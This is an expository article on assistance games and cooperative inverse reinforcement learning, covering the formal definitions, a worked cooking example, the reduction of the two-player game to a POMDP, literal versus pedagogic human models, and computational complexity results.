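# Solving assistance games as POMDPs, and whether to model the human as literal or pedagogic

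## Helping someone whose goal is hidden

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and a robot work toward the same goal, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has to help while it is still learning the goal from what the human does. "Robot" here is the usual term for any artificial agent, with or without a body. Researchers use the model in human–robot interaction and in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

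Designers usually build a goal-directed machine by writing a reward function, which scores outcomes, and letting an algorithm find the behaviour with the highest score. They often write the wrong function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that better algorithms make this problem worse, because a more capable system is better at exploiting the gap between the stated objective and the intended one. In an assistance game, the robot instead starts with a set of possible goals and a probability for each, and it earns reward only by serving the goal the human really has.

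The idea has two origins. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an assistant that watches a person and chooses helpful actions without seeing the person's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named the model a hidden-goal MDP, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published a longer journal treatment in 2014. One of their applications was a desktop assistant that guesses which folder a user is heading for and offers a shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a similar model in AI alignment research and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Both are now commonly called assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes such games as an alternative to training AI assistants on human ratings of their answers.

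### The formal definition

In the notation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistance game consists of

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions a^H and a^R;
- Θ, the set of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the true one;
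- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which both players receive and which depends on the goal;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior probability distribution over starting states and goals;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

The starting state and the goal θ are drawn at random from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know P₀. At each step the two players see the current state, choose their actions, collect the shared reward and see each other's actions. Timing varies between papers. Fern and colleagues let the players alternate, while Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the human move first in every step so that the robot can respond at once.

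A goal can be anything that determines the reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example of a coding task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. In the standard game, θ stays the same throughout. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the goal may change every round and the players have to learn over many rounds how to interpret each other.

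A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy π_H may depend on θ, whereas the robot's policy π_R can depend only on what the robot has seen. Together they earn the expected return

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ) ],

the average discounted sum of rewards over everything that chance might do. The pair of policies with the highest J is the joint optimum. If one player's policy is fixed, the other player's best response is the policy that makes J as high as it can be against that one.

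Because the human and the robot share a reward, both gain when the robot learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this alone gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, with no separate bonus for either. A human action therefore both advances the task and gives the robot information about θ, and the action that best advances the task may not be the most informative one.

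Hidden-goal MDPs and CIRL treat the human differently. In a hidden-goal MDP, the problem description includes the human's policy along with the transition probabilities. This policy is a fixed rule, not necessarily a good one, that gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. The human is part of the environment, and only the assistant makes decisions. In CIRL, the human is a second decision-maker who can change behaviour to suit the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as crucial because a human whose policy is fixed in advance cannot choose to teach.

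### Watching an expert is not enough

Before assistance games, the standard tool for learning what someone wants was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An IRL algorithm takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas an ordinary planning algorithm starts with a reward function and finds good behaviour. A robot could use IRL to infer a person's reward function by watching them, and then act on it.

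Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with this approach. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. This is easy to fix by making the human's reward the robot's objective and letting the robot learn what that reward is. Second, IRL treats the person as an expert who performs the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps, show it where the spare beans are and let it try, and the robot would ask what the buttons do. Standard IRL can't represent any of this, because the robot only observes and the human acts alone.

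### A cooking game

A small example from Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the definitions concrete. A human and a robot prepare a meal from meat, bread and tomatoes. The human wants one of two dishes:

| Dish | Meat | Bread | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Soup | 1 | 1 | 2 |

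At each step, each player adds one unit of one ingredient or waits. Both receive a reward of 1 if they produce exactly the dish the human wants, and 0 otherwise. The human cannot tell the robot which dish they want, a restriction that represents the difficulty people have in specifying their goals. The robot initially assigns probability 1/2 to each dish.

The state of the world is the count of each ingredient so far, and Θ contains the two recipes. Players can't take an ingredient back, so one tomato rules out the sandwich and a second piece of meat rules out both dishes.

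### Planning without seeing the goal

Suppose for now that the human follows a fixed rule. At each step, she ignores the robot and adds an ingredient her dish still lacks, chosen uniformly at random.

If the robot knew the dish, it would face a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent may be unsure what its actions will lead to, but it always knows its current state. The cooking robot would know the counts and the dish, and would be unsure only which ingredient the human will add next.

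The actual robot does not know the dish. Fern and colleagues model this situation as a collection of MDPs, one for each goal, where the assistant is in one of them but cannot see which. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the full state and instead receives observations, each with a known probability in each state. In the kitchen, the full state consists of the ingredient counts, which the robot sees, and the dish, which is hidden. The robot gets evidence about the dish by observing the human's actions.

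An agent in a POMDP acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues explain why this is enough: a correctly computed belief already contains everything that past actions and observations can reveal about the present state. Here the only hidden part is the goal, and the goal never changes, so Bayes' rule gives a short update. When the human takes action a^H in state s, the robot's belief b(θ) becomes

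b′(θ) = b(θ) · π_H(a^H | s, θ) / Σ_θ′ b(θ′) · π_H(a^H | s, θ′).

The assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by the chance that a human with that goal would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the human starts with meat. A human who wants a sandwich does this half the time, since the dish needs meat and bread. A human who wants soup does it a third of the time, since any of the three ingredients will do. Multiplying by the prior of 1/2 for each dish gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the sandwich and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for soup. After rescaling, the robot's belief in the sandwich rises from 1/2 to 3/5. Starting with bread has the same effect. If the human starts with tomatoes, the robot can be certain the goal is soup, because a human who wants a sandwich never adds them.

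With a belief of 3/5, the robot must choose among conditional plans, each consisting of an action now and a further plan for each thing the human might do. In a version of the game that lasts only two steps, one such plan is to add bread, then wait if the human meanwhile added meat or bread, or add tomatoes too if she added tomatoes. When she wants a sandwich, the plan always works because she supplies the missing piece on her second turn. When she wants soup, it works with probability 1/6, because she has to start with tomatoes (probability 1/3) and then happen to choose meat over more tomatoes (probability 1/2). If the two dishes are equally likely, the plan's value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12.

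If one branch is changed so that the robot answers meat with tomatoes, the plan succeeds half the time for either dish. Its value is then 1/2, a little less than the original plan's, but it becomes the better plan if the robot's initial belief in the sandwich is below 2/5. The value of any conditional plan is the average of its values under the separate goals, weighted by the belief, and solving a POMDP means finding the plan with the highest average.

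When the dishes are equally likely, the best plan in the two-step game averages 7/12. A robot that knew which dish the human wanted would average 3/4 with the same human, so not knowing the goal lowers its average by 1/6. Even the robot that knew the dish would sometimes fail, because the human ignores it and may add the same ingredient.

If the game has a third step, the robot can wait when there is one meat and one bread on the counter, and the human can finish a sandwich by the end of the second step or soup by the end of the third. In a longer game, waiting would also let the robot learn which dish she wants in time to act on it. POMDP planning doesn't need a special category for such moves because, as Kaelbling and colleagues stress, every action both changes the world and brings in information, and the best plan weighs the two together.

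### People who make mistakes

The human in these calculations never adds a useless ingredient. Real people do, and a robot that gives such a slip a probability of zero will draw a firm conclusion from it. Most work therefore uses a softer rule, Boltzmann-rational choice:

π_H(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)).

Q is the value of taking action a and then carrying on, for a human whose goal is θ. β measures how reliably she picks good actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the best action more often. In the limit she always chooses the best action, splitting her choices evenly when several are tied for best. The kitchen example has used this limiting rule so far.

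A lower β makes the robot more cautious. Suppose every ingredient the dish needs has value 1 and every other ingredient has value 0, and ignore the option of waiting. With β = 3, a human who wants a sandwich reaches for tomatoes about 2% of the time. After seeing the human take tomatoes first, the robot still gives the sandwich a probability of about 7%, compared with zero for a perfect chooser. With β = 1, that probability is about 32%, and the robot would do well to watch another move before committing.

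The formula leaves open what goes into Q. The human may value an action as if she were working alone, or she may also count what the robot will learn from it and do next. The robot should infer different things from the same tomato in these two cases. Anyone building such an assistant therefore has to decide how to compute a good policy for the robot when there are too many goals and possible plans to list. They also have to decide whether to assume that the human simply pursues her goal (a literal human) or also chooses her actions to teach the robot that goal (a pedagogic human).

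## Turning the two-player game into one planning problem

The kitchen robot could plan on its own because the human followed a fixed rule. In the full assistance game, she and the robot can each adapt to the other, so neither can work out a best policy without knowing the other's. Researchers reduce this to a problem for a single planner in two ways. They can plan for both players at once, which gives the joint optimum, or they can fix the human's policy and compute the robot's best response to it. Both approaches lead to a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the world state and θ, but the planner has different actions to choose from in each.

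### Planning for both players at once

Planning for a team is hard when its members know different things, because each has to form beliefs about what the others know and believe. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, avoid this problem for teams that share some of their information. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the information that all members share. Since the coordinator lacks the members' private information, it gives each member a table that lists an action for everything the member might privately know, and the member looks up the entry that matches what it knows.

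Their smallest example has two controllers. Each sees a shared signal and a private signal, both either 0 or 1, and then picks one of two actions. Each controller can see four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator that has already seen the shared signal only needs to give each controller a table with two entries, one action for each value of the private signal. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of tables for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in all. This smaller search excludes no strategies, because any pair of strategies consists of one pair of tables for each value of the shared signal.

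Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to assistance games, where it becomes simpler because the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ. Her table is a decision rule, δ: Θ → A^H, with one action for each possible goal. The robot doesn't need a table, so the coordinator just gives it an action. In the cooking game, the coordinator might tell the robot to add meat and tell the human to add bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. The coordinator finds out which dish she wants only by seeing which ingredient she adds.

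The coordinator's problem has these parts:

- The hidden state is (s, θ). The coordinator sees s but not θ.
- An action is a pair (δ, a^R), a decision rule for the human and an action for the robot.
- When the coordinator acts, the human looks up a^H = δ(θ). The world moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, δ(θ), a^R), and θ stays the same.
- The coordinator observes the human's action a^H, along with the new world state.
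- The reward is R(s, δ(θ), a^R; θ).

The next state, the observation and the reward depend only on the current hidden state and action, as a POMDP requires. The hidden state space has |S| × |Θ| elements, no more than if the robot were planning alone.

The coordinator can do exactly as well as the two players. Given any pair of policies for the players, the coordinator can look at the shared history at each step, work out what the human would do for each possible θ, and use the result as the decision rule. It can work out the robot's action from the same history. The game then unfolds just as it would have without a coordinator. The players can also carry out any coordinator policy themselves. Both have seen everything the coordinator has seen, so each can work out the coordinator's next instruction and do their own part. They don't need an actual coordinator, as long as they agree on its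 policy before the game starts. The best coordinator policy therefore gives the joint optimum.

### Why the robot's belief is enough

Like any agent in a POMDP, the coordinator can act optimally on its belief. It already sees the world state, so it is uncertain only about θ, and it has the same evidence about θ as the robot. Its belief is therefore the robot's belief, b. After the human takes action a^H under decision rule δ, the update is

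b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = a^H, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise.

The coordinator assigns zero probability to every goal for which the rule prescribed an action other than the one the human took, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The new world state adds no evidence about the goal, because its probability depends only on the old state and the two actions, which the coordinator has already seen.

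Some optimal coordinator policy therefore depends only on s and b. It gives the players an optimal robot policy π_R(s, b) and an optimal human policy π_H(s, b, θ). The human uses s and b to work out which decision rule applies, then applies that rule to θ to get her action.

Later papers disagree about what the human's policy depends on. Laidlaw and colleagues write that earlier results guarantee an optimal human policy that depends only on the state and θ, citing Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. But in the cited paper's corollary, the optimal pair of policies depends on the state and the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell later wrote the human's policy explicitly as a function of the state, the robot's belief and θ, and Lazarski and Fisac use the same three inputs.

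A small game shows why the human's policy has to depend on the robot's belief. A prize is in one of four boxes, and only the human knows which. At each step she can press a left or a right button. The robot may open one box, at any step, and the visible state doesn't change until it opens one. If the penalty for waiting is small, the best plan takes two presses. The first shows which pair of boxes holds the prize, and the second shows which box of that pair. For some boxes, the human has to press left and then right, although only the robot's belief has changed in between. If her policy depended on s and θ alone, she would have to press the same button twice, or choose at random with the same odds each time, and two presses would not always identify the box. Adding a step counter to the visible state would fix this example, but not games in which chance affects how much the robot has learned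 by a given step.

Laidlaw and colleagues adopt the restriction for simplicity. The robot still has a best response, since one exists for any fixed human policy. But the human they assume may help the robot less than the best possible human would.

The belief is also enough only when both players use policies of this kind. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one controller bases its actions on the whole shared history, another may need the whole history to predict them. For example, if a person copies whatever the robot did two steps ago, the robot would have to remember that action to predict what the person will do.

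### The number of decision rules

The coordinator's problem has a small hidden state but a very large set of actions. A decision rule has one entry for each goal, and each entry can be any of the human's actions, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator can pair each rule with any robot action, which gives |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| joint actions at every step. Each player in the cooking game has four actions, so the count grows like this:

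| Recipes | Decision rules | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

Hadfield-Menell gives 32 joint actions for two recipes, but 4² × 4 is 64. Each additional recipe multiplies the number of joint actions by four, even though each player still has only four actions. As Malik and colleagues note, exact POMDP algorithms perform poorly with large action sets, so this method works only for very small games. They later found a way to compute the human's reply to each robot plan without listing the rules.

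In the two-step cooking game with two recipes, one can find the joint optimum by hand. In the first step, the robot adds one portion of meat, and the human adds one portion of bread if she wants a sandwich or one of tomatoes if she wants soup. In the second step, the human finishes a sandwich by adding more bread while the robot waits. If she wants soup, one player adds bread and the other adds tomatoes. The pair always produces the right dish, for an average reward of 1.

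### Fixing the human's policy

The alternative is to decide in advance how the human behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and co-authors, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), with showing that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. They call it an assistance POMDP. The human's policy becomes part of the environment's dynamics:

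P(s′, a^H | s, θ, a^R) = π_H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R).

The hidden state is still (s, θ), and the robot still observes the human's action and the new world state. But the planner now chooses only the robot's action, so the cooking game has four actions per step whether there are two recipes or ten. Hadfield-Menell uses the same name for a version in which the players take turns, so the robot sees the human's action and its effect on the world before responding.

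The calculation in which the human adds a needed ingredient at random was an assistance POMDP. The robot's best plan averaged 7/12, or 3/4 if it knew the dish. The joint optimum is 1, and changing the robot's policy can't close the gap.

If the designer instead fixes the human's policy to her half of the joint optimum, the robot's best response earns 1, the same as the joint optimum, and the planner still has only four actions to consider. In general, a best response to a fixed human policy never earns more than the joint optimum, and it earns the same when that human policy is part of an optimal pair. An assistance POMDP therefore avoids the search over decision rules, but someone must first supply a good description of the human.

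If the designer does not know how the human makes mistakes, the robot has to learn that too. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) studies an assistant that knows neither the person's reward function nor their biases. The assistant keeps a belief about both and uses it to plan. Including the biases enlarges the hidden state. With two possible dishes and three possible biases, for example, the robot has six combinations to tell apart.

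One way to search for a good pair of policies is to fix the human's and improve the robot's, then fix the robot's and improve the human's, until neither changes. Nayyar and colleagues warn that this finds a pair that neither player can improve alone, which need not be the best pair. Hadfield-Menell proves the same for assistance games with an example. A human demonstrates a task in a place without lava, and the robot then works in a place where it can choose whether to go near lava. Two goals are equally likely and differ only in whether lava is good or bad, and several demonstration paths are equally good for both. If the human picks among those paths at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. If the robot ignores which path she picks, she has no reason to pick more carefully. If they instead agreed that one path means lava is good and another means it is bad, the robot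 would always choose correctly.

### Why an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used best responses to examine standard IRL's assumption of an expert demonstrator. They studied apprenticeship games, in which the human demonstrates during a learning phase and the robot then acts alone during a deployment phase. They show that, because the robot gets no more information about θ during deployment, it does best by acting as if θ equaled its average under the robot's belief.

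In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A human who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. The robot's best response is to make 90 staples after seeing two staples, 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

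Now suppose the human knows that the robot will respond this way. Counting both players' output, she is choosing between

- 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ);
- 51 of each item, worth 51;
- 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

The mixed option is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.45 and 0.55. If θ is 0.49, for example, making two staples earns her 1.02 straight away, and making one of each earns 1.00. But making one of each lets the robot earn 4.10 more later, so the total is 51 instead of 46.92.

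The robot's responses are still the best ones after she changes her policy, so neither player has a reason to change again. But the expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects it. The theorem shows only that there are apprenticeship games in which br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E, where br means "best response to" and π_E is the expert's policy. The benefit may be small. In this game, the human's change of policy raises the total reward, averaged over all values of θ, from 69 to about 69.27.

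The effect was much larger in a simulated navigation task. The human first steers a robot around a grid, and then the robot navigates by itself from a random square. The reward depends on how close the robot is to several known locations, each with a weight between −1 and 1 that only the human knows. An expert demonstrator heads for the most rewarding location and stays there, so the robot learns little about the others. A demonstrator who wants to teach can visit several good locations instead.

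To generate such teaching paths, the researchers had the simulated human choose the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) records how much a path is exposed to each location, and φ_θ is the average exposure the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ. The first term is the reward from the demonstration, the second penalizes paths that would mislead the robot, and η sets the balance between them. This approximates the human's best response to a robot that uses a standard IRL algorithm.

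They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, with either three or ten locations. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses during deployment by acting on its estimate of the weights instead of the true ones. According to the figures in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, teaching cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three locations and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. With ten locations, the error in the robot's estimate of the weights fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, so the robot could act considerably better without knowing the weights much more accurately.

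These results come from simulated humans who knew which learning algorithm the robot was using. The regret figures leave out any reward the human gave up while demonstrating. The results show how much a teacher could gain under favourable conditions, but not that people would teach this way.

The researchers then varied how reliably the robot expected the human to choose good paths. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour thinks many sets of weights would lead to the same path, so the human cannot show it which set is right.

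Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn, even if they do the task somewhat less well as a result. A robot that treats such a demonstration as ordinary expert behaviour is making a false assumption.

### What the joint optimum takes for granted

The coordinator's solution is optimal only if the players can carry it out, which requires them to agree on their policies before the human learns θ. The two-step cooking game shows what can happen if they don't. In a second solution to that game, the robot still starts with meat, but the human waits if she wants a sandwich and adds bread if she wants soup. Each player then adds bread if she waited, or tomatoes if she added bread. This also produces the right dish every time.

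| | Human wants a sandwich | Human wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| First convention | adds bread | adds tomatoes |
| Second convention | waits | adds bread |

Suppose the human uses the first convention and the robot uses the second. She wants a sandwich and adds bread, but the robot concludes that she wants soup and adds tomatoes, which ruins the sandwich. Each player is following a policy from an optimal pair, but the pairs are different. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow a coordinated policy is clearly infeasible in reality, although they write that the solution might still help in training people to be better teachers.

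Players might instead learn a convention by playing repeatedly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which the human's policy in each round is a decision rule and the assistant's policy is a reply to each action it might see. They measure success by assistance regret, the difference between the reward the players get and the reward the best joint policies, chosen with hindsight, would have gotten. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, which require the sequence of goals, one for each round, to be fixed before play begins. They prove that without this restriction there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally. Their results show that players can develop a convention without agreeing on one first, if they have enough rounds.

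The players also need to start from the same prior, and the human has to keep track of the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fisac note that a shared prior lets either player compute that belief, and that the update depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done with a different goal. In the game with four boxes, suppose the human wrongly thinks the robot has already ruled out the third and fourth boxes. She presses right to indicate the second box rather than the first. The robot still considers all four possible, so it takes the press to mean the third or fourth. The same error can occur with a shared prior if she loses track of how many times she has pressed.

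The reduction also assumes that the human knows her own goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its model, a robot helps a human choose repeatedly among options whose rewards she has to learn by experience. Her private information then includes everything she has learned so far, rather than just a fixed θ. The coordinator's hidden state has to include it too, so the reduction loses much of its simplicity. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports that the pair can still learn as well as possible if the human uses her choices purely as coded messages about what she has observed. But if the robot decodes them differently from how she encodes them, the pair can do arbitrarily badly.

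Finally, Malik and colleagues stress that the robot's half of the joint optimum is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. Suppose the players have agreed on the first cooking convention, and a human who wants soup adds bread by mistake. The counter now holds one meat and one bread, and the players could still finish the soup if they both added tomatoes. But the robot is certain that she wants a sandwich, so it waits, and the soup ends up one portion of tomatoes short.

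## Why exact solutions are out of reach

If an assistance game has a fixed number of steps, a program that plans for both players, or for the robot alone, could in principle list every conditional plan, calculate the value of each and keep the best. But the list soon becomes too long for any computer.

### Counting plans and beliefs

A conditional plan for the cooking robot names one action for the first step, one for each of the four things the human might do next, one for each of the sixteen ways she might act over two steps, and so on. In a game of T steps, a plan therefore contains

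N = 1 + |A^H| + |A^H|² + … + |A^H|^(T−1)

choices, and the robot has |A^R|^N plans. The coordinator has 64 joint actions instead of four when there are two recipes, so it has 64^N plans.

| Steps | Choices in each plan | Plans for the robot, with the human's policy fixed | Plans for the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,024 | about 10⁹ |
| 3 | 21 | about 4 × 10¹² | about 9 × 10³⁷ |
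| 4 | 85 | about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ | about 3 × 10¹⁵³ |

Exact solvers avoid much of this work. Value iteration, the standard method that Malik and colleagues describe, starts at the last step and builds longer plans out of shorter ones. It records each plan's value under every goal and discards plans that are not the best at any belief. But if 100 plans remain after one step, there are 4 × 100⁴ = 400 million candidates for the next, because the robot can take any of four actions and follow each of the four human actions with any of the 100 plans.

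More goals make the beliefs harder to cover. A belief over |Θ| goals has |Θ| − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. Suppose a planner stores its best action only for beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of one tenth:

| Goals | Dimensions | Beliefs to store |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 66 |
| 6 | 5 | 3,003 |
| 10 | 9 | 92,378 |
| 20 | 19 | 20,030,010 |

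The planner needs this many entries for every state of the world. A realistic set can also contain far more than twenty goals. If each goal consists of twenty independent yes-or-no preferences, there are more than a million possible goals.

### What the hardness results cover

These counts rule out brute force, but a cleverer method might still exist. To study that possibility, complexity theorists turn planning into a yes-or-no question: is there a policy that earns at least K on average? Finding the best policy can't be easier than answering this. They then sort problems by the resources a computer needs in the worst case:

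- P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains those where it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP contains those where it can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

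Each class includes the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently rewritten as a case of it, so it is one of the hardest problems in the class. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP, but not that it differs from NP or PSPACE.

| Planning problem | Horizon | Worst-case difficulty |
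|---|---|---|
| MDP | finite | P-complete |
| POMDP | finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | finite | NEXP-complete |
| POMDP | infinite | undecidable |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved the first two results. Hiding part of the state takes planning from P to PSPACE, where an algorithm that is fast in every case is very unlikely, though nobody has ruled one out. The finite-horizon POMDP result applies when the number of steps is at most the number of states.

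A Dec-POMDP, or decentralized POMDP, is a team problem in which each member acts on its own observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that solving one is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. Since P and NEXP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as most theorists believe, no exponential-time algorithm can either.

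The proof is simpler in an earlier version by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000). It uses a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may sit next to each other. In the corresponding game, each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other saw. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their squares are adjacent and their tiles aren't allowed to be. They can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Coin flips choose the squares one binary digit at a time, so a game with only 80 flips can require a plan that covers about a trillion squares.

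With an infinite horizon, the problem becomes undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question correctly in every case. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for POMDPs with and without discounting. With discounting, a planner can still get arbitrarily close to the best value by ignoring rewards far enough in the future. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, all rewards after the first 44 steps are together worth less than 0.1, out of a possible total of 10. But the planner still has to solve the 44-step problem. Without discounting, even approximating the best value is undecidable.

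### What the coordinator reduction gains

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, so a designer who used a general Dec-POMDP algorithm would face the NEXP result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the coordinator does better because the only private information in an assistance game is θ, which never changes. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state has to include everything each agent has privately observed. An agent that receives one of four private signals at every step could have any of about a million histories after ten steps.

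For a short horizon, this lowers the complexity of finding the joint optimum from NEXP to PSPACE. A decision rule has only |Θ| entries, so a program can try the coordinator's instructions one at a time and reuse the same memory, though it may still take exponential time.

The reduction also avoids undecidability when the game has finitely many states, actions and goals. Each human action only eliminates goals, so the coordinator's belief is always the prior restricted to the goals that remain. There are at most 2^|Θ| − 1 such beliefs from a given starting state, or 3 for two recipes and 1,023 for ten. The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary MDP, though a very large one, and can solve it exactly even with an infinite discounted horizon.

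This depends on the human following her decision rule perfectly. If she is Boltzmann-rational, no action rules out a goal, and the robot's belief can keep taking new values forever. The undecidability theorem covers POMDPs in general, where the hidden state can change, so it does not settle this case.

The joint optimum can be hard to find even when the human and the robot each act only once. Suppose the human can press one of several buttons to signal which job she has in mind, and the robot then brings one of many toolboxes, each suitable for certain jobs. They can succeed at every job only if some choice of one toolbox per button covers all the jobs. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete. The difficulty grows with the number of buttons, toolboxes and jobs.

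### Fixing the human does not make planning easy

With the human's policy fixed, the only thing hidden from the robot is a goal that never changes. Fern and Tadepalli showed in 2010 that finite-horizon hidden-goal MDPs are nonetheless PSPACE-complete, like general finite-horizon POMDPs, and that they remain so even if every action has a predictable effect on the world. Predictable effects make general POMDPs only NP-complete, but in a hidden-goal MDP the human's choices can still be random.

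Fern and colleagues prove this with logical formulas of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃…", followed by a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition is a possible goal. The human sets the "for every" variables at random, and the assistant sets the others. The assistant earns 1 if the human's condition holds at the end. It doesn't know which condition is the human's, so it can be sure of the reward only if it can satisfy all of them whatever the human does. A policy with an average reward of 1 therefore exists exactly when the formula is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

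In this proof the goal affects how the world changes, which the definition of an assistance game does not allow. The argument still works if the human's fixed policy includes flipping a switch when her condition becomes true.

Fern and colleagues call these cases "pathological" because the human's actions reveal almost nothing useful about the goal until it is too late to help. They therefore study a narrower model, the helper action MDP, in which the human is competent and bad help does no harm. Before each of her actions, the assistant offers to help with one action. If that action suits her goal, she accepts and the assistant receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, she ignores the offer. Opening doors for someone and suggesting folders on a computer both fit this model.

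Solving even this model is PSPACE-complete if the environment is unpredictable. If the environment is predictable and there is a fixed limit on how many actions suit the human at any moment, minimizing the worst-case number of rejected offers is NP-complete. This minimization takes polynomial time if only one action suits her at any moment.

In that easiest case, the answer depends on how the routes to the goals branch. If the human will leave a corridor by one of 1,024 exits, an assistant that always suggests walking on will be wrong at most once. If the 1,024 destinations instead lie at the ends of paths that split in two at every step, the assistant may be wrong ten times.

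Fern and colleagues also prove that a simple policy works well throughout the helper action model, including the PSPACE-complete cases. The assistant keeps a list of goals that fit what it has seen and offers the action that suits the goals with the most total prior probability. Each rejection rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. The expected number of rejections is therefore no more than the entropy of the prior, a measure of uncertainty that is at most log₂|Θ|. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the human rejects at most ten offers, however long the task lasts. In some cases no policy can average fewer than half that many.

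The guarantee relies on bad offers being free. In the cooking game, a robot that wrongly adds tomatoes ruins the sandwich.

### Easy games and good approximations

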